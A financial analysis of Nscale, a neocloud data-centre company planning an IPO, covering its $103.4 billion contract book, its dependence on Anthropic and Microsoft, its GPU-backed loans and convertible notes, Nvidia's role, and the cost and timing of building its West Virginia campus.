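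## What Nscale's signed contracts are worth

On 31 August 2026, Nscale had $103.4 billion of total contract value, the revenue its signed contracts would bring in if they all ran their full term. Nscale's backers and critics mostly base their arguments on this figure. Two smaller totals, about $51 billion and $56.4 billion, also circulate. They measure different things, but are easily mistaken for older or competing versions of the $103.4 billion figure.

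### Three totals that don't match

The $51 billion figure comes from Nscale's talks with prospective investors in early August. A total like this includes the full value of a multi-year contract as soon as both sides sign. A six-year, $6 billion deal adds $6 billion immediately, even if the customer will pay $1 billion a year and the first payment is two years away.

The $103.4 billion comes from Nscale's S-1, which also gives a figure for "active" contracts, those already in service. That figure was about $2.6 billion on the same date, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). A contract is active when its capacity is built and earning revenue, according to *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The other $100.8 billion is for capacity that customers have ordered but can't yet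 use.

Nscale's contract total rose by about $52.4 billion between early August and the end of the month. The Anthropic agreements, worth up to $44.6 billion, account for 85% of that. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, which relays The Information's account of Nscale's investor documents, attributes the rise to Anthropic and to contracts with other AI developers. If so, Nscale's smaller customers added about $8 billion in a few weeks, though the early August figure was too rounded to give an exact amount.

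The reported backlog of $56.4 billion is the hardest of the three figures to explain. Backlog normally means contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Nscale has earned only about $360 million since the start of 2024, which explains little of the difference between the backlog and the $103.4 billion in contracts. The backlog must therefore leave out about $47 billion of contracts for another reason. It can't include the Microsoft and Anthropic agreements in full, since together they come to $88.4 billion.

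Without Anthropic, the total would be $58.8 billion, close to the $56.4 billion backlog. The backlog may date from before the Anthropic deal, or it may exclude that deal because of its conditions. The difference matters to investors because the second explanation would mean that Nscale's own accountants consider its largest contract too uncertain to count. Without a definition and a date for the $56.4 billion, investors can't use it to judge whether the contract book has grown or shrunk.

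### What Anthropic has agreed to rent

Aker, an Nscale shareholder, told the stock market in August that Nscale had won a contract of roughly $45 billion, but did not name the customer. Reuters then identified the customer as Anthropic, citing an unnamed source. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* gives a term of six years and a size of around 460 megawatts. Nscale is to use Nvidia's forthcoming Vera Rubin systems at Monarch, its campus in West Virginia.

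Rijo describes "a series of agreements" worth "up to" $44.6 billion. Spread evenly over six years, that maximum comes to about $7.4 billion a year, roughly eleven times what Nscale currently earns from all its customers.

Anthropic is also paying more for each unit of power than Nscale's other customers. Nscale had 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity at the end of August. If that includes the 460 megawatts for Anthropic, Anthropic accounts for one third of the capacity and 43% of the contract value. Nscale would therefore lose a larger share of its revenue than of its capacity if Anthropic left. Newer chips may explain the higher price, since they do more computing with the same electricity.

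Payments presumably begin as the computers enter service. The first 2 gigawatts at Monarch are due in 2028, according to 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, which draws on a Bloomberg report about the filing. Anthropic needs less than a quarter of that, so it could start paying before the phase is complete, but Nscale is unlikely to collect much from the contract in its first year as a listed company.

Before Anthropic took the West Virginia site, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for it in March and withdrew in the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree and usually leaves either free to drop the main deal. Google also passed on the capacity, according to Stanciuc. Both companies know the market for computing power well, so a prospective shareholder should want to know why they declined.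 They may have disliked the price or the timetable, or had enough capacity elsewhere. Anthropic still signed for about $45 billion within months, so the refusals don't show that the site was unwanted.

### What Microsoft has agreed to rent

Microsoft's $43.8 billion comes from several agreements it has signed since late 2025, which run as late as 2033. The best documented is an October 2025 order for around 200,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about 104,000 would go to a Texas campus with an initial capacity of 240 megawatts. Another 75,000 were for previously announced projects in Britain and Norway, and a site at Sines, Portugal, was to have roughly a tenth as many as Texas.

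Nscale would not comment on the price. Newsio's *Nscale eyes IPO amid fresh 14 billion deal with Microsoft* (2025) values the new part at $14 billion and cites a calculation by the broadcaster CNBC that puts the whole order, including the earlier projects, at around $23 billion. The whole order works out at about $115,000 per GPU. At that price, a GPU running day and night for 5.7 years, the average length of Nscale's contracts, would earn a little over $2 an hour. Nscale has to use this income to buy, house and power the chip and to pay interest on the loan.

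If CNBC's estimate was about right, Microsoft's commitments have nearly doubled since then. That is good evidence that Microsoft wanted more of what Nscale offers, at least until this summer. Microsoft also received an option on another 700 megawatts in Texas from early 2027, but it doesn't have to use it, so investors shouldn't count the option as revenue until Microsoft exercises it.

The $103.4 billion total dates from August, before Microsoft withdrew from the Loughton project in October. If the total included any of that project, that part would now have to be subtracted, unless Microsoft has moved the order to another site. Nscale says its other Microsoft contracts are unaffected, but that doesn't establish how much the Loughton contract was worth.

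### What became of OpenAI

OpenAI was supposed to be the first large customer at Aker and Nscale's data centre in Norway. Bloomberg reported that the two companies presented OpenAI as the "anchor customer" when they announced the project in July 2025. An anchor customer commits early to a large share of a building, which helps the developer borrow money and attract other customers.

OpenAI left the Norwegian and British projects in April 2026, according to 李. Microsoft took its place in Norway, and Google plans to do the same in Britain. Todorova describes the British project only as paused, but in either case OpenAI was no longer the customer Nscale had advertised.

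The episode supports both sides of the argument about Nscale. Announcing a famous tenant guaranteed very little, but when Nscale lost that tenant, Microsoft, which has far more money of its own, took the Norwegian capacity. Nscale could find a replacement because computing power was scarce in the spring of 2026. That would be harder in a year when several data centres were looking for tenants at once, and the swap also made Nscale more dependent on Microsoft.

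### How much depends on two customers

At the end of August the contract total broke down as follows:

| Customer | Contract value | Share of total | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $44.6 billion | 43% | Six years |
| Microsoft | About $43.8 billion | 42% | To 2033 |
| All others | About $15.0 billion | 15% | Various |

Nscale's revenue so far has also depended heavily on a few customers, but not necessarily the same ones. Microsoft provided about 73% of it in 2025, 金融界 reported. In the first half of 2026, 52% came from a single customer that Nscale declined to name in the prospectus. Microsoft is an obvious candidate. 智东西's *被黄仁勋看中，曾辍学挖矿的他，拿下3000亿AI算力大单，把公司估值做到2300亿* (2026) suggests that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may be a hidden large customer. ByteDance and Nscale had reportedly held talks, but the prospectus doesn't mention ByteDance, so this is conjecture. Shareholders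 can't judge whether half of Nscale's current revenue will last without knowing who the customer is.

Other neoclouds also depend on one or two large customers. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft and Meta together accounted for roughly half of Nebius's annual sales. If Microsoft decided to build more and rent less, Nscale, CoreWeave and Nebius would all suffer at once and would compete for the same replacement tenants.

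### How the contracts bind

A contract for future computing power is like a lease on a building that doesn't exist yet. The customer agrees to rent a set amount of capacity for a set number of years. The supplier then has to raise the money, build the site, install the chips and show that they work. Regular rent starts only after that, although some customers pay a deposit earlier to help fund construction.

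Neocloud contracts are often "take-or-pay", meaning that once the capacity is ready, the customer owes the agreed fee whether or not it uses the machines. Lenders accept such contracts as support for a loan mainly because of this obligation. If the Anthropic agreements follow this pattern, Anthropic would have to keep paying for idle chips even if demand for its Claude models fell.

The Anthropic agreements set project milestones and strict standards for keeping the computing power continuously available, and Anthropic may terminate them if Nscale falls short, according to 金融界 and 李. Anthropic may also terminate if Nscale fails to secure financing, according to Eastmoney, and in September Nscale had no binding commitment from anyone to fund the project.

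The availability standard still matters after the opening. A fault in the network or the cooling can stop an entire training job. A supplier that keeps failing could lose the customer partway through the six years, with much of the debt still to repay. Keeping an installation this large running on its own power plant will also be new to Nscale.

All of these reported rights depend on a failure by Nscale. Nothing in the accounts of the filing suggests that Anthropic can leave simply because it has changed its mind, which is good for Nscale. But if Nscale missed a deadline and computing were still scarce in 2028, Anthropic would probably wait for the late site, because it would have nowhere better to go. If rents had fallen, it could leave or demand a lower price. Anthropic is therefore most likely to cancel when Nscale would find it hardest to replace the lost income.

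A delay could be expensive for Nscale even if the customer forgives it. If a contract ends on a fixed date, opening the site a year late permanently loses a year of rent, about $7.4 billion in Anthropic's case. If the six years start when the capacity is ready, Nscale collects the same rent later, but interest on its loans builds up in the meantime. It is also unclear which applies to the Microsoft agreements, because their 2033 date could be a firm end date or an estimate that assumes every site opens on time.

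### From contracts to revenue

Nscale preliminarily estimates that its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $307.5 million. Revenue for the first six months was $140.6 million, which leaves about $167 million for the third quarter. At that rate, or $668 million a year, Nscale would take about 155 years to bring in $103.4 billion.

The 155-year figure shows that nearly all the contracted revenue has to come from capacity that isn't yet running. At the third-quarter rate, Nscale would work through the $2.6 billion in active contracts in about four years, which is a reasonable length for contracts of this kind. So there is no sign that customers with working capacity are failing to pay for it.

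Investor documents described by The Energy Mag give a revenue figure of about $18 billion a year, which is the contract total divided by the average term of 5.7 years. The figure is illustrative and isn't a company forecast. It is about 27 times the third-quarter rate and assumes that all the contracts run at once. In practice, some sites will open years after others, and the earliest contracts may be close to ending when the last ones begin.

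Nscale's recent growth doesn't help much in judging whether it can reach an annual revenue rate of $18 billion, because data centres add revenue in large steps as they open. Revenue was about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported, which leaves roughly $104 million for the second. It then rose by about 61% in the third. If it kept growing by 61% every quarter, it would pass the $18 billion rate around the middle of 2028, close to when Nscale hopes to have West Virginia running. If it rose by the same $63 million every quarter instead, that would take more than 17 years. A useful projection would need an estimate of when each site will be ready.

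### Firm demand or conditional promises

Nscale's case is that some of the strongest companies in the industry have signed for years of capacity. Microsoft can easily afford its share. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it has signed computing deals of similar size with other suppliers, including $50 billion with Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX, according to The Next Web. Those deals show that Anthropic wants a lot of computing capacity, but they also give it other suppliers to use if Nscale delivers late.

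Lenders have given some independent support for the contracts' value. On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion of loans for sites in Ward County, Texas, and Madison, North Carolina, which it will draw in stages, mainly to pay for GPUs and related equipment. Both loans received investment-grade ratings, meaning that the rating agency thought default fairly unlikely. A two-year-old company with large losses would struggle to get such a rating on its own credit, so the ratings probably depend largely on the customer contracts behind the loans. The Ward County rating may also reflect Nvidia's agreement to guarantee up to $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations there, reported by 金融界, which protects the site from one of the ways it could fail.

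The sceptics can point out that these loans are for smaller projects and that the largest contract still has no committed financing. They also doubt that the demand is as independent as it looks. 金融界 describes "circular" deals, in which AI developers promise to rent from neoclouds, the neoclouds buy chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia invests in both. Each deal makes the next look safer, though much of the money comes from the same few companies. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that AI developers it helps to fund account for about a quarter of the business it expects next year. Such customers may be able to pay today, but if investors become less enthusiastic, their demand and Nscale's funding could fall at the same time.

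Redburn, the research arm of the bank Rothschild & Co, advised clients in September to sell shares in Nscale's listed competitors. It warned that investors can't take these companies' sales growth for granted because it depends closely on access to capital, a warning that also applies to Nscale.

Even if Nscale's contracts are delivered in full, they are worth far less to shareholders than their headline value, because most of the revenue goes on chips, power, buildings and interest. *What the Price Believes* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values the contracts at $16 billion if delivered. By its analysis, anyone paying more for the company is assuming that the Monarch campus will fill up and get financing. This is one analyst's estimate, but it is a better starting point for valuing the shares than the headline $103.4 billion.

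The sceptics are more convincing about the total value of the contracts, though Nscale is right that there is demand, since customers clearly want the capacity. The Anthropic part of the total is the least certain to produce revenue, because Nscale has to finance and build a huge project before Anthropic owes the regular rent. The Microsoft part looks safer because some sites are closer to completion and Microsoft has already paid for service, but the withdrawal from Loughton shows that it isn't certain either.

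The contracts themselves could provide better evidence. Companies usually have to attach their most important agreements to an S-1, with sensitive details blacked out. The most useful clauses would be those that set the date after which Anthropic may cancel, any grace period for delays, and what Anthropic would owe if it left without cause. A signed, binding loan for West Virginia would be even stronger evidence, since lenders would have read the unredacted contract before risking billions on it.

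An updated figure for active contracts would be a simpler test, and investors may get one before a March listing. CNBC estimates that the GPUs planned for Texas alone account for about $12 billion of Microsoft's order. If that campus is fully running by then, the active total should be several times the $2.6 billion Nscale reported in August. If the total has barely grown, investors will have good reason to doubt the dates for West Virginia as well.

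## Whether Nscale can pay for what it has promised to build

Nscale had $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September 2026. It needs at least $30 billion to build the West Virginia campus for Anthropic, and more to finish several smaller sites. Rent from existing customers can't cover the difference, because Nscale spent more on serving them in the first half of the year than they paid. The money has to come from lenders, private investors and eventually the stock market.

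### What the accounts show

Nscale's September filing showed revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, up from $10.4 million a year earlier, and a net loss of $1.02 billion (Holloway, 2026, *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge*). The loss in the first half of 2025 was $368.9 million (杨, 2026, *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*). Nscale attributed much of the increase in revenue to GPUs that began operating in Portugal and Norway.

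The November amendment extends the figures to nine months, with estimates of $307.5 million for revenue, $1.69 billion for the net loss and $5.52 billion for debt. Nscale had not finished closing its books for the quarter, and its auditor, KPMG, had not audited or reviewed the numbers, EconoTimes reported.

Nscale lost about $672 million in the third quarter on revenue of about $167 million. These figures come from subtracting the first half from the nine-month totals, a loss of $1.69 billion and revenue of $307.5 million. A CNBC summary on the website Stock Analysis wrongly gives the nine-month totals as quarterly figures. The third-quarter loss was larger than the first-half average of $510 million a quarter, but the loss for every dollar of revenue fell from $7.26 to about $4.

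Debt grew far faster than either. Nscale owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June, so it took on nearly all of the $5.52 billion in the next three months.

Some of the borrowed money has already paid for capacity that earns revenue. Contracts in service were worth about $6.4 billion when Nscale filed the amendment on 12 November, Dina reported, up from $2.6 billion at the end of August. The $3.8 billion increase is about a third of what CNBC's estimate implies for Microsoft's GPUs in Texas, where Nscale had scheduled the first deliveries for the third quarter. Spread over the average contract length of 5.7 years, $6.4 billion would bring in about $1.1 billion a year, well above the third quarter's annual rate of $668 million. This is the best recent evidence that Nscale can turn signed contracts into rental income, but contracts in service are still only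 about 6% of the value of all signed contracts, which had reached $105.8 billion.

### How much of the loss is cash

Nscale estimates an operating loss of $837.5 million for the nine months, compared with $67.6 million a year earlier. An operating loss is the shortfall between revenue and the cost of running the business, before interest and other financial items. Those items account for the remaining $854 million of the net loss, slightly more than half.

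Part of the operating loss comes from ordinary spending. In the first half, according to Rijo, Nscale spent $189.6 million on delivering its services, $49 million more than it received for them, and another $51.3 million on product and technology. A year earlier, it spent $7.8 million on delivering services that brought in $10.4 million. The most likely reason for the change is that a new site needs rent, power and staff before all its GPUs bring in revenue. If so, the margin should improve as the sites fill. If direct costs still exceed revenue in the full accounts for 2026, that explanation will be harder to believe.

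The operating loss also includes depreciation, which spreads the cost of a GPU over the years it is used, and the value of shares given to staff. Neither uses cash when it is recorded. Nscale spends the cash for a GPU when it pays the supplier, so a year of heavy building can use up its cash without adding much to the reported loss.

Interest can explain only a small part of the other $854 million. Even if Nscale had owed the full $5.52 billion throughout the third quarter and paid 10% a year on it, interest for the nine months would have come to about $145 million. Nscale took on more than $2 billion of that debt only in the second half of September. Leases can add some interest, but around $700 million of the loss probably has another cause.

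The most plausible cause is revaluation. When a company promises investors shares at a later date, accounting rules can treat the promise as a liability. If the company's valuation then rises, the liability grows with the value of the promised shares, and the company records the increase as a loss, although it pays out no money. Nscale's valuation rose almost fivefold after it had made several such promises, including its SAFE of October 2025 and the warrants it issued to Nvidia, which give Nvidia the right to buy shares at a set price.

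Another neocloud, the Australian company Sharon AI, lost $430.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $1.9 million, and $400.4 million of that loss came from revaluing convertible notes, according to *Sharon AI lifts contract value to USD $8.8 billion* (Bacudo, 2026). This doesn't establish how Nscale's own loss breaks down, but it shows that very little of a large reported loss can be spending.

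The cost of building is a bigger threat to Nscale than its operating losses. Even if the whole operating loss were cash spending, it would average about $93 million a month, and the cash Nscale held in September would cover more than three years of it.

### How Nscale borrows against its chips

Most of Nscale's 2026 loans pay for particular sites or chips. The exception is the revolving credit facility, which the company can borrow from, repay and borrow from again.

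| Signed | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| February | $1.4 billion | GPUs in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK |
| May | $790 million | The Narvik data centre in Norway |
| July | $900 million | Flexible funds for the wider build-out |
| August | Up to $1.85 billion | GPUs and equipment in Ward County, Texas |
| August | Up to $1.2 billion | GPUs and equipment in Madison, North Carolina |

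The February and August facilities are delayed-draw term loans, which a company takes in stages as it buys GPUs, with the GPUs as security. Such a loan usually begins with a customer contract. The borrower sets up a separate company to hold the contract and own the chips, and lenders promise to lend that company up to a maximum sum. It draws money towards the bill when each batch of chips is due, paying interest on what it has drawn and a small fee on the rest. Once the chips are running, the customer's payments go into an account that the lenders control. The money covers running costs first, then interest and repayments, and the parent company gets what remains. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips and rent them to somebody else or sell them.

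Nscale signed the $1.4 billion loan on 12 February, but its total debt at the end of June was $137.4 million, so it had drawn less than a tenth of the loan by then.

Investment funds supplied much of that loan. Nscale (2026) announced in *Nscale Signs a $1.4bn Delayed Draw Term Loan Backed by GPUs* that PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led it and that lenders offered more than the company had asked for. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026) also lists Stonepeak and Neuberger as investors and names Goldman Sachs as the only bank that structured and placed the loan. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes the loan as part of a wider move towards private credit, in which funds lend directly to companies. Blue Owl had also invested in Nscale's SAFE, so it stands to gain from a higher share price as well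 as from interest.

Lenders to the February facility take more risk on the chips than they would under the usual arrangement. The law firm Milbank (2026), which advised Nscale, said the money would buy GPUs to serve several contracts. Digitalisation World's *Nscale secures $1.4bn loan for AI infrastructure expansion in Europe* says it can also pay for clusters still in the "pipeline", which suggests that some had no signed customer yet. The lenders may insist on a contract before releasing each instalment. If they don't, they are relying on someone renting or buying the GPUs.

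The safety of a loan secured on GPUs depends on how fast the chips lose value. Suppose a borrower takes $100 at 8% interest to buy GPUs and repays it in equal yearly instalments of about $25 over five years. After two years, the borrower still owes about $65. If the chips lose value evenly over a six-year life, they are then worth about $67, just enough to cover the debt. If they lose 30% of their value every year, they are worth $49, and the lender is about $16 short if the borrower stops paying.

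This case worries Todorova, whose analysis counted about $3 billion of financing, before the August loans doubled the total. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year, so a 30% annual fall is plausible. But the shortage of computing has so far helped older chips keep earning money, and under a take-or-pay contract the lender needs the resale value only if the customer fails or has grounds to end the contract.

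### Why the August loans could be rated investment grade

The ratings apply to the two loans, not to Nscale itself. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* links the campus funded by the Texas loan to Microsoft's order for about 104,000 GPUs. Microsoft has the highest credit rating that the agencies give, and if it pays on time, the project can repay its lenders even while Nscale as a whole loses money.

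The loan is also small compared with the project. The $1.85 billion comes to about $17,800 for each of the 104,000 GPUs, well below the likely price of a chip of this generation with its share of the server. CNBC's estimate implies that Microsoft will pay roughly $12 billion for the Texas capacity. The loan is only about 15% of that, so the lenders could recover their money even if the rent fell far short. Nscale has to raise the rest of the purchase price from shareholders, customer deposits or other borrowing, and whoever supplies it has much less protection.

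The loan can thus have a good rating while shareholders face a large risk, and the lease in Texas adds to that risk. Nscale rents the site from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin miner, for ten and a half years, and must also pay the taxes, insurance and maintenance. The lease probably runs until at least 2036, while Microsoft's agreements end by 2033. Nscale would then owe several years of rent on a site with no tenant yet for that period. Lenders will presumably want their money back before Microsoft's agreements end, and Nvidia's guarantee of up to $860 million protects the landlord.

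The situation at Madison, where a partner operates the site, is less clear, but its rating suggests that the agency saw a reliable source of payment there too. Neither rating covers the far larger project in West Virginia.

The Narvik loan works similarly, but the lenders are banks. Nscale (2026) announced in *Nscale Secures $790 Million in Financing to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout in Norway* that ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Eksfin, Norway's state export credit agency, had committed $790 million. The agreement allows for another $790 million to expand the site by 115 megawatts, but the lenders have not committed to provide it.

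The five facilities total about $6.1 billion. Excluding the convertible notes it had just sold, Nscale had around $3.2 billion of debt in September, which suggests that it had used roughly half of the available credit. At 8%, interest on $3.2 billion would be about $250 million a year, more than a third of annualized third-quarter revenue. Most of the unused half can only pay for the sites its lenders agreed to finance.

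### The notes sold before the IPO

The convertible notes in the pre-IPO round were different because their holders have no claim on any particular chips. On 15 September, Nscale agreed to sell $2.1 billion of unsecured notes to a group of investors and another $1 billion to Nvidia, 杨 reported from the filing. Ten days later the group's portion had grown to $2.36 billion, bringing the total to $3.36 billion. Third Point led the round, and Apollo, Citadel, Hudson Bay Capital, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and 8090 Industries also took part, according to Stanciuc.

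Nscale had wanted to raise $3.5 billion, including $1.5 billion from investors led by Third Point and about $2 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia committed $2 billion, about 60% of the money raised, while the other investors supplied about $1.36 billion, $140 million less than planned. Investors that don't sell chips were still willing to put in more than $1 billion, but the total overstates their interest because most of it came from Nvidia.

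The notes' double-digit discount to the IPO price is normal for investors who commit before a listing. In the same month, Nvidia bought shares in another company, SB Energy, at a 10% discount to SB Energy's IPO price.

Because the conversion price follows the IPO price up to the $30 billion cap, a lower valuation dilutes existing shareholders more. At a 15% discount, the $3.36 billion of notes converts into about $3.95 billion of shares, which is 13% of a company worth $30 billion but 23% of one worth $17.5 billion. Nscale would also have to sell new shares to the public at the lower valuation.

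Nscale can't convert the notes into shares until it lists, so debt that investors expected to hold for a few weeks or months stays on its balance sheet into 2027. The delay probably affected Nvidia's second billion too. The filing described it as notes or non-voting shares, "as applicable", due on about 16 November. Nscale hadn't listed by then, so Nvidia presumably received notes, which added to Nscale's debt, whereas shares would have reduced its need to borrow.

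The notes are unsecured, so their holders would be paid from whatever was left after Nscale had repaid the lenders who have the GPUs as security. Investors usually ask for something in return for waiting, such as interest that builds up, a larger discount after a certain date, or the right to convert at a fixed price without an IPO. They also usually set a repayment date, which is the term that matters most to anyone buying shares in March. The holders have good reason to extend it if a listing is close, since a forced repayment could reduce the value of the shares they hope to own. But if the listing was delayed by another year, Nscale might have to offer them better terms or repay billions that it had already spent on building.

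### Nvidia as supplier, investor and guarantor

Nvidia sells Nscale its most expensive equipment. It also owns more than 5% of Nscale through warrants it received in the Series B round, has committed $2 billion to the convertible notes, and guarantees part of the lease in Texas. At the end of October it was considering a further guarantee, potentially worth billions, for the Anthropic site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026).

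A guarantee from Nvidia would help Nscale borrow and, unlike another investment in notes, would take no cash from Nvidia up front. Nvidia would have to pay the lenders only if the project couldn't, and in the meantime it would sell the chips. Because the lenders would be relying on one of the world's most valuable companies, they could lend more at a lower rate.

The objection to such circular deals is that they make Nscale look stronger than it is, because Nvidia can get its investment back as chip sales. Stanciuc puts Nvidia's shareholdings in companies that buy its chips at around $99 billion, so the practice extends far beyond Nscale. In the late 1990s the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel similarly lent heavily to their own customers, and both suffered large losses when demand collapsed and the customers couldn't pay.

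Nvidia's defenders can reply that suppliers of expensive equipment often help customers buy it, as aircraft makers routinely do. Nvidia also knows better than any bank what a used GPU can earn, and could find another customer for the chips if Nscale failed. Its $2 billion is small beside the tens of billions Nscale has to spend, so most of the money for the chips must come from others. In Texas, the rent that repays the lenders comes from Microsoft, which can pay without Nvidia's help.

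That reply is more convincing for Texas than for West Virginia. A guarantee for the Anthropic site would expose Nvidia to weak demand from Anthropic, construction problems at Nscale and a fall in the resale value of Nvidia's chips, all of which could happen together if the AI boom ended. The guarantee would make lenders safer only by moving the risk to Nvidia. Nvidia's willingness to help is good evidence that Nscale will get its chips, but it is a poor guide to what Nscale's shares are worth, because Nvidia can profit from the chip sales even if the shares fall.

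Nscale also depends on Nvidia's internal decisions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November, the day Nscale filed its amendment, and venture investors told The Information that they expected fewer deals from the company. NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) that Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later, so the immediate danger has eased. But Nvidia is still discussing a guarantee, which could fall through for reasons unrelated to Nscale. Anthropic can leave if the funding misses a deadline, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*.

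### The bill for the Anthropic campus

Nscale still has to raise $30 billion for the campus, about five times the total of the loans it signed between February and August. In September, it had no binding commitments for that money.

Nscale will also have to spend the money sooner than it had indicated. It says in its prospectus that it needs more financing for 2027, according to *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* (Dobler, 2026). A Wall Street Journal summary on Stock Analysis describes "a significant increase in its short-term spending forecasts". The timing makes sense for a campus due to receive its first power in the first half of 2028. Generators, cooling equipment and servers take months to make, so Nscale has to order much of the equipment during 2027, and suppliers often want deposits. The earlier spending probably also explains why Nscale withdrew its assurance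 that its resources would last twelve months.

With a second $1 billion from Nvidia, the cash Nscale had in September would come to about $4.6 billion. Nscale could use some of this to place early orders while it arranges a loan, but the project might never get its main financing, and Nscale needs the same cash for its other sites. It would be safer to sign the loan first, though a deadline in the customer's contract may make that impossible.

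### What the Anthropic contract could repay

If the campus costs $30 billion and Anthropic pays the full $44.6 billion evenly over six years, Nscale would receive about $7.4 billion a year. The $14.6 billion left after paying for the campus would have to cover running costs and interest before Nscale made any profit.

Running costs include fuel, maintenance, staff and insurance. At 15% of revenue they would be about $1.1 billion a year, or $6.7 billion over the contract. The 15% is an assumption, and the cost of running about 1,000 gas generators could make it too low.

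The interest rate is also uncertain, but recent bonds from a smaller data centre company give a guide. PolarDC (2026) set out terms for €800 million of four-year bonds paying 6 percentage points above EURIBOR, the rate at which euro-area banks lend to one another, which makes 8% if EURIBOR is about 2%. Nscale's rated loans should be cheaper, but an unguaranteed loan for West Virginia could easily cost more. At 8%, repaying $30 billion in equal yearly instalments over six years costs about $6.5 billion a year, and interest over the six years totals $8.9 billion.

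On these figures Nscale would end the contract about $1 billion short. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Rent left after running costs, per year | Loan payments, per year | Surplus or shortfall over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $30 billion, 8% interest, 15% running costs | $6.3 billion | $6.5 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 6% interest | $6.3 billion | $6.1 billion | +$1.3 billion |
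| 10% interest | $6.3 billion | $6.9 billion | −$3.4 billion |
| Running costs of 25% | $5.6 billion | $6.5 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| All the money borrowed a year before the rent starts | $6.3 billion | $7.0 billion | −$4.1 billion |
| $23 billion to repay from this contract | $6.3 billion | $5.0 billion | +$8.1 billion |

Most of the results are close to zero relative to the size of the project. The starting case is generous in some ways, because it treats all the money as debt, although shareholders normally expect a higher return than lenders, and leaves out interest during construction. It also uses a minimum for the cost and a maximum for the revenue.

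The last row shows what could make the contract clearly profitable. The Information's estimate of more than $50 billion a gigawatt implies about $23 billion for the 460 megawatts that Anthropic has ordered. If the other $7 billion goes on land, gas pipelines and a power plant that later customers will also use, the Anthropic contract should not bear all of those costs. Nscale would then have a respectable surplus from its first contract and a site ready for more. The share of the $30 billion that will serve only Anthropic is therefore one of the most useful figures the company could disclose.

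Even in the less favourable cases, Nscale would own the campus when the contract ended. The chips would be six years old and worth little, but a building with its own electricity could last for decades, and Nscale could take on a new tenant without paying the full cost of starting again. This is a reasonable long-term case for the project, but shareholders would have to wait until about 2034 for much of their return, while lenders would collect theirs from the start.

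If an Nvidia guarantee lowered the interest rate from 8% to 6%, Nscale would save about $2.3 billion over the six years, enough to turn the shortfall in the starting case into a small surplus. Nvidia would probably charge for the guarantee, though, and its fee might offset part of that saving.

### What a $3 billion IPO would cover

An IPO that raised $3 billion would pay for a tenth of the campus at most. The banks' fees would come out first, leaving $2.91 billion if they were 3%. Nscale could also spend the proceeds on more than the West Virginia campus. According to Rijo, the filing assigns them to "general corporate purposes", which include other data centres, technology and day-to-day operating costs.

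Nscale could build more if it used the IPO money to support borrowing. Lenders to a construction project usually want its owners to contribute part of the cost. If lenders asked for 20% to 30%, Nscale would need $6 billion to $9 billion from shareholders or other investors who rank behind the lenders. A $3 billion IPO would supply between a third and a half of that. The listing would also convert the existing notes into shares. The conversion would bring in no new cash, but it would remove $3.36 billion of debt and make Nscale a safer borrower.

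Nscale could raise the rest by selling more shares after the listing, bringing in a partner to own part of the campus, or asking Anthropic to pay some of its rent in advance. It could also build in smaller phases and use the rent from the first to help pay for the next, if Anthropic's deadlines allow. Without one of these, Nscale would need another $3 billion to $6 billion from investors and more than $20 billion of loans for this campus alone, even if it raised $3 billion by listing in March.

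## Whether the sites can be powered and built on time

By mid-November 2026 Nscale had about 50,000 GPUs running, or 11% of the 461,000 it had installed or contracted to install. The other 411,000 need buildings and electricity as well as money. Some of the sites for them are already partly in service, but the largest site, in West Virginia, isn't due to start until late 2027, and one in Essex may not get enough grid power until the 2030s.

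### From a plot of land to the first rent

A developer first secures land, planning permission and a source of electricity, which can be a grid connection or on-site generation. Builders then put up the data centre or convert an existing building, and electricians install transformers and backup power. The cooling has to be ready before the chips are installed. Nvidia's current systems pack 72 GPUs into one cabinet, which gives off too much heat for fans alone to remove, so engineers pipe liquid directly to the chips. The GPUs arrive late in the process because they are expensive and lose value while they sit idle. Technicians connect them into one network and test it, and the customer then runs its own tests before accepting the capacity.

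Under one of the Anthropic agreements, the service term for each batch of capacity begins only once Anthropic has accepted it, EconoTimes reported. A late delivery under that agreement therefore delays the rent without shortening the contract. Even with the GPUs installed and working, Nscale would earn no rent on them from Anthropic until the acceptance tests were over.

Getting power to a site usually causes the longest delays. The grid operator may have to build a substation or strengthen lines many miles away, and other applicants may be ahead in the queue. A developer can rarely speed this up by spending more. Leaking pipes, faulty network equipment and late chip deliveries are also common, but they tend to delay a project by weeks or months rather than years.

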